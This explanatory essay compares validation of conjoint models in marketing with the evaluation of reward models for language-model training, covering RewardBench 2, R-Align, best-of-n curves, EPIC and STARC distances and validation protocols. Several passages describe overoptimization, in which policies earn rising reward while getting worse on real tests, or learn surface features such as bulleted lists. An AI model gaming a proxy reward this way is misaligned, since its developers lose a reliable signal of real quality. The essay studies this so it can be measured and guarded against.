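A company that launches one product rarely learns how the alternatives would have sold. Suppose a conjoint model predicts sales of 100,000 for one laptop design and 90,000 for another. The company launches the first and sells 80,000. The forecast was too high, but the company can't tell whether it chose the better design, because the second could have sold 60,000 or 85,000. The same problem arises when a product sells well. Marriott's Courtyard grew into a large chain, so travelers evidently liked the hotels, but nobody knows how a chain with different features would have done.

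AI developers can make the comparison that Marriott couldn't, by training many copies of a language model, each with a different reward model, and giving all the copies the same tests. Malik and colleagues trained 17 such copies for RewardBench 2, and each run took two days on 16 processors. The evidence about decisions based on reward models is therefore much more direct than the evidence about decisions based on conjoint models.

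### Product lines and the wrong choice model

Marketing researchers often use computers to estimate the cost of a bad recommendation. In *Robust Product Line Design*, Bertsimas and Mišić (2017) used data from a real conjoint survey to find the set of products with the highest predicted revenue. They then recalculated that set's revenue under other models of how customers might choose.

Revenue fell by as much as 23 percent when only the model's estimated values varied, and by as much as 37 percent when the kind of model changed. A company that picks the wrong kind of model could therefore lose more than one that picks the right kind but estimates it imprecisely.

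Their remedy is to choose the product line whose lowest revenue across all the models considered is highest. In the worst case, this line earned up to 14 percent more than the ordinary one when only the values were uncertain, and up to 55 percent more than lines designed for a single kind of model. But if the original model is right, no line can earn more than the one designed for it, so the cautious line will usually earn less.

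These figures are the largest losses and gains, not typical ones, and they depend on which alternative models the researchers included. They are also predictions, as are the loss that Hauser and colleagues calculated for the smartwatch maker and the possible losses in Sturt's simulated shops. In each case, the researchers used a model to estimate the revenue of a product that nobody sold.

Prices are easier to test than designs. An online shop can show the recommended price to half its visitors, chosen at random, and its current price to the rest. If 5.0 percent of visitors buy at one price and 5.5 percent at the other, the shop needs about 30,000 visitors per price to detect the difference reliably. Testing two designs of a physical product means developing and making both. A company that paid for a study to avoid that expense has little reason to also build the design its model ranked second.

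### Ten reward models that took turns as the standard

In an early experiment, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. The policies were small T5 models, which are now outdated. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance may explain the finding, since an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Most later experiments have found that accuracy helps, but not dependably.

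Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model and the same data, but randomly reversed a different fraction of the preference labels for each one. Each reward model then took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the copy agreed with the gold reward on RewardBench's comparisons. They also measured how much the gold reward rose when they optimized a policy against the copy:

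fraction of gain kept = (gold reward using the copy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward using the gold model − gold reward at the start)

If a policy scores 1.0 before training, 3.0 after training on the gold reward and 2.5 after training on the copy, then training on the copy achieved 1.5 / 2.0 = 75 percent of the possible gain. The paper calls this measure the "normalised drop ratio", although a higher value means that less of the gain was lost.

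Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the fraction kept in best-of-n, where the system chose among 1,280 responses to each prompt, and 0.61 in PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results, and the most accurate copy often failed to produce the best policy. The researchers averaged one divided by the rank of that copy's policy over the ten gold rewards. This average would be 1 if the policy always came first, 0.5 if it always came second and about 0.3 if its rank were random. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

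They also tried other test scores, using newly sampled responses:

| Score | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The weak result for calibration makes sense in best-of-n, where the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the selection. Collecting five responses per prompt helped only a little. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But when the researchers fixed the number of human comparisons instead, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

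The quality of the responses in each test pair mattered more. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the pairs contained a middling response and a poor one, and for PPO when they contained an excellent response and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model more often has to compare good responses with each other during training. A benchmark full of obviously bad answers would then predict PPO results poorly, even if every label were right.

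The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to test a reward model on responses from the policy it will train. In PPO, accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of 0.65 with the outcome, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other language models. In best-of-n, accuracy on the policy's own responses had the weakest correlation, at 0.64 compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the others.

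Accuracy also became steadily less useful for predicting PPO results as the researchers used a language model to reword more of the test prompts. Best-of-n was less affected. In best-of-n, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the results on math, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects. In PPO, the correlation between accuracy on math and the results on math was only 0.15. The researchers think this may be because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to the others.

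These correlations could be higher than a developer would see in practice. Random label errors make reward models worse in roughly the same way, whereas real reward models differ in their training data and biases. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well across reward models trained on different amounts of data than across reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

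The PPO results are also noisy. The main experiment, which used no KL penalty, had a correlation of 0.61. In a second set of results, meant to show the effect of the penalty, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one. That increase is hard to interpret because the two correlations without a penalty differ by 0.13.

### Good scores on RewardBench 2, similar policies

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, then used 113 reward models to pick among the responses. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results. The benchmark's factuality questions were the most informative, and its math questions were especially good at predicting results in math and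 coding.

The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference, and results on the seven tests no longer correlated with one another. The 0.87 figure therefore applies when the responses vary a lot in quality. A company running best-of-n with a much stronger model might gain little from a better reward model on questions like these.

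The results with PPO were very different. The researchers trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the 17. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts, highest score | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
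| Tulu base, matching prompts, lowest score | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu base, different prompts | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama Instruct base | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained to be bad | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |

Nine of the reward models started from a Tulu model and learned from prompts like those used in PPO training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Among reasonably good reward models, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy.

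The reward model built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and the best result in best-of-16, but the policy trained with it improved by only 0.4 points. The two other reward models with a Llama Instruct base also did poorly in PPO, and weakening the KL penalty didn't eliminate the gap. A reward model with the right base but training prompts from another source did better, though still worse than the nine.

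Malik and colleagues didn't establish why a mismatched base does so much harm. They found that reward models favor text from their own base model slightly more than other reward models do. Low reward variance could also explain the harm. A reward model may give nearly equal scores to responses from an unfamiliar policy, which would slow PPO but not affect best-of-16.

The benchmark's apparent value can depend heavily on which reward models are included. The published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result across all 17 reward models. Without the three that were deliberately made bad by training on reversed labels, the correlation is −0.72, because those with mismatched base models scored highest and trained poor policies. The correlation for best-of-16 stays positive, at 0.66. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to identify a terrible reward model,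 but should first check that the base model and prompts match when choosing among good ones for PPO.

The researchers saved several versions of each policy during training and reported the best one, which may have made the nine policies look more alike. If a weaker reward model's policy peaked early and then got worse, the table would show only the peak. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using a base model that suits their own policy, instead of simply downloading the model at the top of the leaderboard.

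### Checking the judge's reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before they choose the better response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on tests of its abilities, while the other kept improving.

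The researchers suspected that RRM-32B was often right for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one but gives the bulleted list as its reason, so a policy trained with this judge would learn to write lists.

The researchers measured the problem with a stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge's explanation also matches a reference explanation. RRM-32B picked the right response in 74.7 percent of comparisons on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, but 59 percent of those correct verdicts had a mismatched explanation, so its stricter score was 30.6 percent. The table shows both HelpSteer3 scores and the trained policy's average on eight tests. Before training, the policy averaged 53.9 on those tests.

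| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy with a matching explanation | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| GenRM-RLVR-8B | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| GenRM-R-Align-8B | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| GenRM-RLVR-14B | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| GenRM-R-Align-14B | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | about 54.8 |

The paper doesn't list an average for RRM-32B's policy, but 54.8 is the value that reproduces the paper's published correlations. Ordinary accuracy correlated with the policy results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the stricter score.

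Most of accuracy's apparent disadvantage comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Among the other six, accuracy correlates with the results at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92, but six models are too few to show that the stricter score is really better. The stronger evidence is that two reward models with nearly the same accuracy trained very different policies, and the explanations pointed to the bad reward model. It is unknown whether explanations would identify another bad one.

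The stricter score also depends heavily on one AI system. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, using people's written reviews for HelpSteer3 and only the correct labels for the other two benchmarks. It then checked whether each judge's explanation matched. When tested as a judge, Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest mismatches of any model, which may partly reflect agreement with itself. The two R-Align models were also trained to match explanations written by Gemini, which gave them an advantage on this score. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that there can be several valid reasons for preferring a response, but argue that strong models usually agree on them.

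A newer experiment in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) found no such conflict between accuracy and training results. The researchers trained four reward models from the same base and used each to train a copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. IFEval checks whether a policy follows precise instructions, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to compare its responses with another model's.

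| Reward model | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6% | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2% | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 67.4% | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3% | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The most accurate reward model trained the best policy on all three tests, and the least accurate trained the worst. The middle two swapped places on two tests, but their accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. Three of the reward models were trained on the same 60,000 comparisons, while RC-GRPO could use only the 12,000 that came with human critiques. But all four shared a base model, which may be why accuracy predicted policy performance so well here. The RewardBench 2 results suggest that accuracy would be less useful for comparing reward models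 with different base models.

### Personal preferences and unfamiliar data

The previous experiments tested whether a policy gives better answers in general, while *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its answers suit a particular person. It uses 2,830 questions from an existing collection that also lists what each user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those wishes and one that deliberately ignored them.

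Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.9 percent. Most of the reward models saw only the question and the responses, and nothing about the user. They could beat guessing only because personal wishes overlap with what people generally like. The rejected responses also seem to have been somewhat worse in general, since human reviewers rated them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0. A conjoint analyst would try to estimate each person's part-worths, but each user appears only once here, so a model would have to infer their tastes from their earlier questions.

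The researchers then used six of the reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a small policy, and had another language model check the responses against each user's wishes. The benchmark's ranking of the six models correlated at 0.26 with the best-of-16 ranking and 0.37 with the PPO ranking. Two older personalized benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

These results don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Each reward model's accuracy is precise, as they point out, because it comes from hundreds of comparisons, but the correlation still rests on only six models. Prediction was also easier than it is for most benchmarks, because the policies answered the same questions that the benchmark contained.

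A reward model may also have to score prompts and responses quite unlike its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others, to see whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's labels. With the standard method, a model trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7 percent of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4 percent of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, another dataset about helpfulness. Training on the original labels instead of the weaker model's raised these figures to 79.3 and 61.0 percent, so poor labels explain only a small part of the drop.

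The researchers also tested the reward models on picking the best of four responses to prompts from a third dataset, UltraFeedback, where random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. One of the training methods encourages confident predictions. Another, called anchoring, keeps the model's internal representations close to those it had before training.

| Training data | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Picked the best of four |
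|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Standard | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Confidence | 70.5% | 47.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anchoring | 72.1% | 48.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Standard | 70.3% | 44.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Confidence | 70.5% | 44.2% |

Within each training set, models with higher pairwise accuracy were also better at selecting responses. This relationship was less reliable across training sets. The two models trained with the confidence method had the same pairwise accuracy, but one picked the best response nearly three percentage points more often. Le and colleagues didn't train any policies, so the experiment can't show whether such a gap would grow or shrink during reinforcement learning.

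### How far do the findings conflict?

For best-of-n, accuracy was a useful guide in three of the four experiments that tested it, and the exception had only six reward models. For reinforcement learning, the reported correlations range from 0.22 to 0.72, and the correlation from Frick and colleagues' experiment with DPO is near the top of that range.

Much of this spread could be chance. With seven reward models, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.9, so the *R-Align* result doesn't contradict the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The range of reward models tested matters at least as much as chance. Accuracy looks valuable when an experiment includes some very bad reward models, but much less so when all are decent or when they differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as their base model.

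The experiments also define success differently, often by a model's judgments. Wen and colleagues used a reward model as the gold standard, Ma and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4. If a judge and a reward model both favor long or heavily formatted answers, a policy that learns to write them will appear to improve. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by having people vote on the trained policies' responses, although people can also favor long or heavily formatted answers.

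A policy can improve on one test and get worse on another. In the *R-Align* experiment, the policy trained with GenRM-RLVR-8B rose from 26.5 to 53.1 on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses, but fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on the 2025 AIME, a math competition. Some of that may be a real trade-off, since the training prompts came from ordinary chatbot users, who mostly want something other than competition math. The gain is harder to verify than the loss, because it depends on an AI judge's judgments, while AIME answers can be checked against an answer key.

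## What can be measured besides agreement on held-out choices?

Training a policy is an expensive way to test a reward model, and a bad result may mean either that the reward model is wrong or that training failed to raise the reward. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a model that ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. A robot trained with this model goes to A, as the person wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the worst of the three. A conjoint model with the same error would pick the right product to launch but the wrong replacement if a supplier failed.

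### Recovering known preferences

Chrzan used artificial respondents to compare two models' predictions. Simulations also let researchers compare the estimated part-worths with the true ones, because the researchers set the preferences themselves. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, ran simulations under 32 combinations of conditions, including four ways of choosing the questions. Their own method, which adapts each question to the person's earlier answers, did particularly well when tastes varied a lot and part-worths were large relative to the noise.

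The simplest score is the average gap between true and estimated part-worths, but it penalizes a wrong scale even when the ranking is right. The angle between the true and learned weights ignores scale, and researchers who learn rewards for robots have often used it instead. They usually report its cosine, which is 1 when the weights are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a model mixes up the two renters from the earlier example, one with weights of 2 for low rent and 1 for a short commute and the other with the reverse:

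cosine = (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

That is an angle of 37 degrees, whichever apartments are available. But if the features are normally distributed and equally variable, the model ranks 88 percent of pairs correctly in the earlier market where cheap apartments tend to be close, and only 67 percent in the one where they tend to be far away. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) warns that simple distances between parameters are usually a poor guide to how differently two reward functions behave. A neural reward model has no true set of weights to compare with, so researchers compare its scores with a gold reward, as Gao and colleagues did.

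Simulated people also tend to be easier to learn from than real ones. Ellis and colleagues set the noise so that about 95 percent of simulated answers matched the person's true preference. At that noise level, a simulated person who answered the same question twice would give the same answer at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in the Dutch electricity survey. Simulated people also follow the choice formula that the model assumes, so good recovery shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

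### Why adaptive questions make a poor test

Toubia and colleagues' method treats every possible set of part-worths as a point in a region. Each answer rules out the points that would have led to a different choice. If a question has a 90 percent chance of leaving 90 percent of the region and a 10 percent chance of leaving the other 10 percent, the expected remainder is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. A question that splits the region evenly leaves 50 percent. Ten such questions would cut the region to about a thousandth of its size if the person made no mistakes.

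These questions help a model learn but are a poor test of its accuracy. An even split means that the current model gives each product the same probability of being chosen, so its hit rate on the next answer will be about 50 percent with two products and 25 percent with four. A model that predicts 90 percent of ordinary choices correctly and one that predicts 60 percent would both score about 50 percent on two-product questions chosen this way. The even split reflects the model's uncertainty, so the person may still find the questions easy.

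Adaptive questions can also make a comparison between models unfair. If an algorithm picks questions that are hard for one model, another model that is worse overall but has different weaknesses may do better on them. AI developers face the same problem if they test a reward model on the pairs where its predictions were least certain, which are often the pairs they chose for human labeling.

In adaptive polyhedral conjoint analysis, one careless answer can rule out the true part-worths, and the algorithm then bases its later questions on the mistake. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* proposes a version that allows for such errors. For testing, the analyst still needs some fixed or random questions that the algorithm did not choose.

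### Distances between reward functions

Two reward functions can have very different numbers and still lead to the same behavior, for example if one is a shifted or rescaled copy of the other. When a robot collects rewards step by step, a third change, called potential shaping, is also harmless. Suppose the robot gets one point for reaching the kitchen, and someone adds five points for entering the hallway and subtracts five for leaving it. If later rewards aren't discounted, every route from outside the hallway to the kitchen has the same total as before.

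Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores all three changes. It first adjusts each reward using the average rewards for moves from the robot's old and new positions, which cancels the shaping. It then takes the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted functions over a sample of moves:

EPIC distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

A single choice involves no shaping, so the distance depends only on the correlation between utilities. For the three credit cards:

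| Model | Visa | MasterCard | Discover | Correlation with true utilities | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different numbers, same preferences | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Visa and MasterCard swapped | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Order reversed | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1 | 1 |

Mathematicians call a measure like this a pseudometric because the distance between two different functions can be zero (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

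EPIC distances depend heavily on the sample of moves used to measure them. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a moving point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The table shows each reward function's distance from the true reward on three samples of moves, and the true return of a policy trained on that function. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture | Return after training |
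|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed Mirage to make the test fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random moves rarely reached that spot and the expert had no reason to go there, so Mirage looked almost perfect on both samples and still trained a terrible policy. The mixture of expert and random moves revealed the flaw because the expert's moves got past the wall and the random ones then strayed from the path. Very broad samples have a drawback too. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out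 that EPIC also evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances with a stronger guarantee than EPIC, because the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) first removes the differences that EPIC removes. It also removes differences in how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, which don't matter if the action's average reward is the same. It then rescales both functions to a standard size and measures how far apart they are.

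The guarantee applies whenever the learned reward rates a new policy at least as highly as an old one:

true loss from switching ≤ U × (best possible true value − worst possible) × distance

U is a constant that depends on the environment. If U were 3 and the distance were 0.05, no switch that the learned reward favors could lose more than 15 percent of the range between the best and worst policies. There is also a lower bound, so a large distance means that some favored switch does real harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that without a lower bound, two functions could be far apart and still cause little regret. EPIC's upper bound on regret depends on the size of the reward numbers, which can be huge even when all policies are about equally good. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments,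 a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

The guarantee is weaker in a large environment because the constant U can be large. Take the model that ranks 100 options correctly except that it puts the worst one first. If the true values run from 1 to 100 and the model gives the worst option 101, the correlation is 0.94 and the distance is 0.17. With 10,000 options and the same mistake, the distance falls to 0.017, but anyone who picks the model's top-ranked option still gets the worst one. One version of STARC gives these same distances for a single choice, so U has to be at least 6 in the first case and 58 in the second. For all the texts that a language model could write, a bound like this would guarantee almost nothing.

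Estimating the distance is also difficult outside small environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with an equivalent one, which should have given a distance of zero. Their estimate was 0.90, against 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the test functions as expected but couldn't be used in the bound.

Both distances ignore scale on purpose, so they miss the pricing errors and slow training that a wrong scale can cause.

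The biggest obstacle is that both distances require knowing the true reward. We can observe people's choices but not their utilities, so neither distance can compare a model with a real buyer or reader. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a much larger set of human data and measuring distances from that. They also suggest comparing learned models with one another, reasoning that a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. That reasoning is weak when the models were trained on data from the same raters, because they may share the same mistakes.

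### Testing the response that wins

A best-of-k curve measures how well a reward model selects from k responses as k grows. For Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as math and programming questions. For every k from 1 to 32, they drew k of the responses at random, took the one the reward model scored highest, and recorded how often it was correct.

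The same calculation can be done with five responses, A to E, of which only B and C are correct. One reward model ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them B, A, D, C, E. Each model ranks the correct response higher in four of the six pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect response, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 67 percent.

| Responses drawn (k) | First model's pick is correct | Second model's pick is correct | At least one correct response in the draw |
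|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The models necessarily tie at k = 2 because picking from two responses is the pairwise test. The curves separate at larger k because the first model ranks the wrong response highest, and larger draws are more likely to include that response.

Frick and colleagues summarize each curve by its highest point, its end score, and the average squared gap between the pick and the best response available. The first model's curve peaks at 50 percent and ends at 0. Its average squared gap is 0.50, compared with 0.14 for the second model. A high peak with a low end score is a sign of overoptimization, and many reward models' curves did fall on one set of programming tasks.

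The curves need a true score for every response, which is easy to get when a program can check the answers but hard to get for poems. They also can't reveal errors that rarely appear among 32 responses. If the language model writes an overrated response once in a thousand attempts, it will appear in only 3 percent of sets of 32. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of responses were correct, so the curves are better for comparing reward models than for forecasting how much a product will improve.

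In the DPO experiment, accuracy predicted the trained policies' results better than the curve scores did, but the curve scores may be more useful for methods such as PPO.

### Estimating best-of-n from a log

A company that runs a chatbot may have a log of one response per prompt, with the outcome of each response, such as whether the answer was right or the user clicked on it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such a log to estimate the results of best-of-n before deploying it.

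The idea is to give more weight to logged responses that best-of-n would have been likely to pick. Suppose a fraction F of the chatbot's responses to a prompt score below the logged one. Ignoring ties,

weight = n × F^(n − 1)

With n = 4 and F = 0.9, the other three responses all score lower with probability 0.9³ = 0.73. The response could have been any of the four draws, so its weight is 4 × 0.73 = 2.9. A response in the middle of the ranking (F = 0.5) has a weight of 0.5. The company can estimate F by drawing extra responses and scoring them with the reward model. It doesn't need outcomes for the extra responses. It also doesn't need the probabilities the chatbot assigns to its text, which companies that rent a model often can't see.

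Weighted outcomes alone are noisy, so the method starts from a rough prediction and corrects it:

estimated value = average predicted outcome of the winners + average of [weight × (logged outcome − predicted outcome)]

The correction removes bias even when the predictions are poor. In tests on school math problems, uncorrected predictions were so far off that their 95 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value once n reached 4.

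However, the log must contain enough responses of the kind that best-of-n would select. As n grows, nearly all the weight falls on a few top-scoring responses. If no scores are tied, the weighted log is about as informative as an unweighted log 2/n times its size. In the math tests, 3,973 logged prompts were as informative as about 25 unweighted ones when n was 256. Doubling n requires about twice as many prompts for the same precision.

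That imprecision matters when a company uses the estimates to choose n. With the language model Qwen3.5-4B and an older reward model, choosing from 256 responses lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and no value of n in the test beat using a single response. The estimate at n = 256 was typically off by 5.8 points, so it could easily miss the loss. Picking the n with the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73 percent of repeated tests. Schweisthal and colleagues also tried a cautious rule that stays at n = 1 unless the low end of a confidence interval shows an improvement. This rule lowered accuracy in 14 percent of the tests. With a better reward model, choosing from 256 responses raised accuracy by 3 to 24 points, depending on the language model, and the cautious rule kept 72 to 89 percent of that gain.

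### Asking only what affects the decision

Researchers can also use behavior to decide which questions to ask. A common acquisition function (a rule for choosing the next question) picks the one that will most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Ellis and colleagues argue that this wastes questions, because many parameter values lead to the same choices.

Suppose a bank doesn't know whether a customer prefers Visa or MasterCard, or whether they care about airport lounges. If all four combinations are equally likely, asking about either one removes the same amount of uncertainty. But if none of the bank's cards include lounge access, only asking about brands can change which card it should recommend.

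Ellis and colleagues propose a method that keeps a set of plausible reward functions and asks the question whose answer would, on average, bring them into closest agreement. The researchers choose how to measure agreement, which could mean predicting the same answers, having a small EPIC distance, or assigning similar choice probabilities to a list of options. Once all the plausible functions agree by that measure, further questions are unnecessary, even if some parameters are still unknown.

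In three simulated tests, the researchers learned preferences in one setting and used them in another. In one, they asked about a robot arm feeding a patient and applied the learned reward to a different arm. In another, they asked about writing quality on a pet health forum and tested the result on a philosophy forum. The new method beat the usual rule in all three, by up to 85 percent. On the forum data, though, questions chosen to predict answers eventually did better than questions chosen to match choice probabilities, even when the researchers scored the result on choice probabilities.

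The reward functions in these tests had few parameters, and Ellis and colleagues leave large neural networks to future work. The method also depends on knowing which options will be available, so if the bank later launches a card with lounge access, it won't know which customers want it.

### Fresh choices about the winner

Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds two plausible reward functions where optimizing either one would give poor results if the other were correct. The person then chooses between the best option under each. A validation test can likewise show people the options that optimization selects. The protocol below combines ideas from both fields and is not a published procedure.

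1. Optimize weakly against the model, for example with best-of-4 or a search through ten product designs.
2. Pick strong alternatives, such as the current product, an expert's choice or the winner under a different model. Record the model's predicted probability that people will prefer its winner to each one.
3. Ask new people to choose, without telling them which option is which and with the order randomized.
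4. Compare the predicted advantage with the observed one.
5. Optimize harder and repeat, including the previous round's winner among the alternatives.

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 400 prompts, with one comparison per prompt at each strength. The alternative is a response that experts wrote.

| Responses per prompt (n) | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 65% |
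| 16 | 84% | 70% |
| 64 | 91% | 69% |
| 256 | 95% | 61% |

Each observed figure has a margin of error of about five points. The gap between prediction and observation grows from 7 to 34 points, but noise alone would also widen it, so the growing gap is not enough reason to stop. The developer should look at the observed column, where the gains end at around n = 16 and the drop by n = 256 is too large for chance to explain easily. The developer should then check the chosen n on a second batch of comparisons, to guard against the optimizer's curse.

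A developer training a policy with PPO can save copies at several points in one training run and test each one. A conjoint analyst can search 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 designs and compare each winner's predicted share with its observed share. Each search produces only one winner, whose appeal may be unusual, so it is better to repeat the searches with models fitted to different halves of the sample and test several winners.

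The table's 1,600 comparisons would take 80 hours at three minutes each, and every extra alternative would add another 80 hours. The developer would also have to generate and score 102,400 responses, which the smaller draws can reuse. The analyst would pay about $800 to $1,200 for 400 new online respondents who each answer four tasks, at the rates in the messenger bag study. In-person respondents would cost $40,000 to $60,000, plus the cost of building the winning designs.

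New raters can share the old raters' biases, so checking whether the answer is correct is the better test for code and tax advice. The new raters' choices also lose their value as a test once the developer trains on them, so the developer must collect a new batch for each retrained model.
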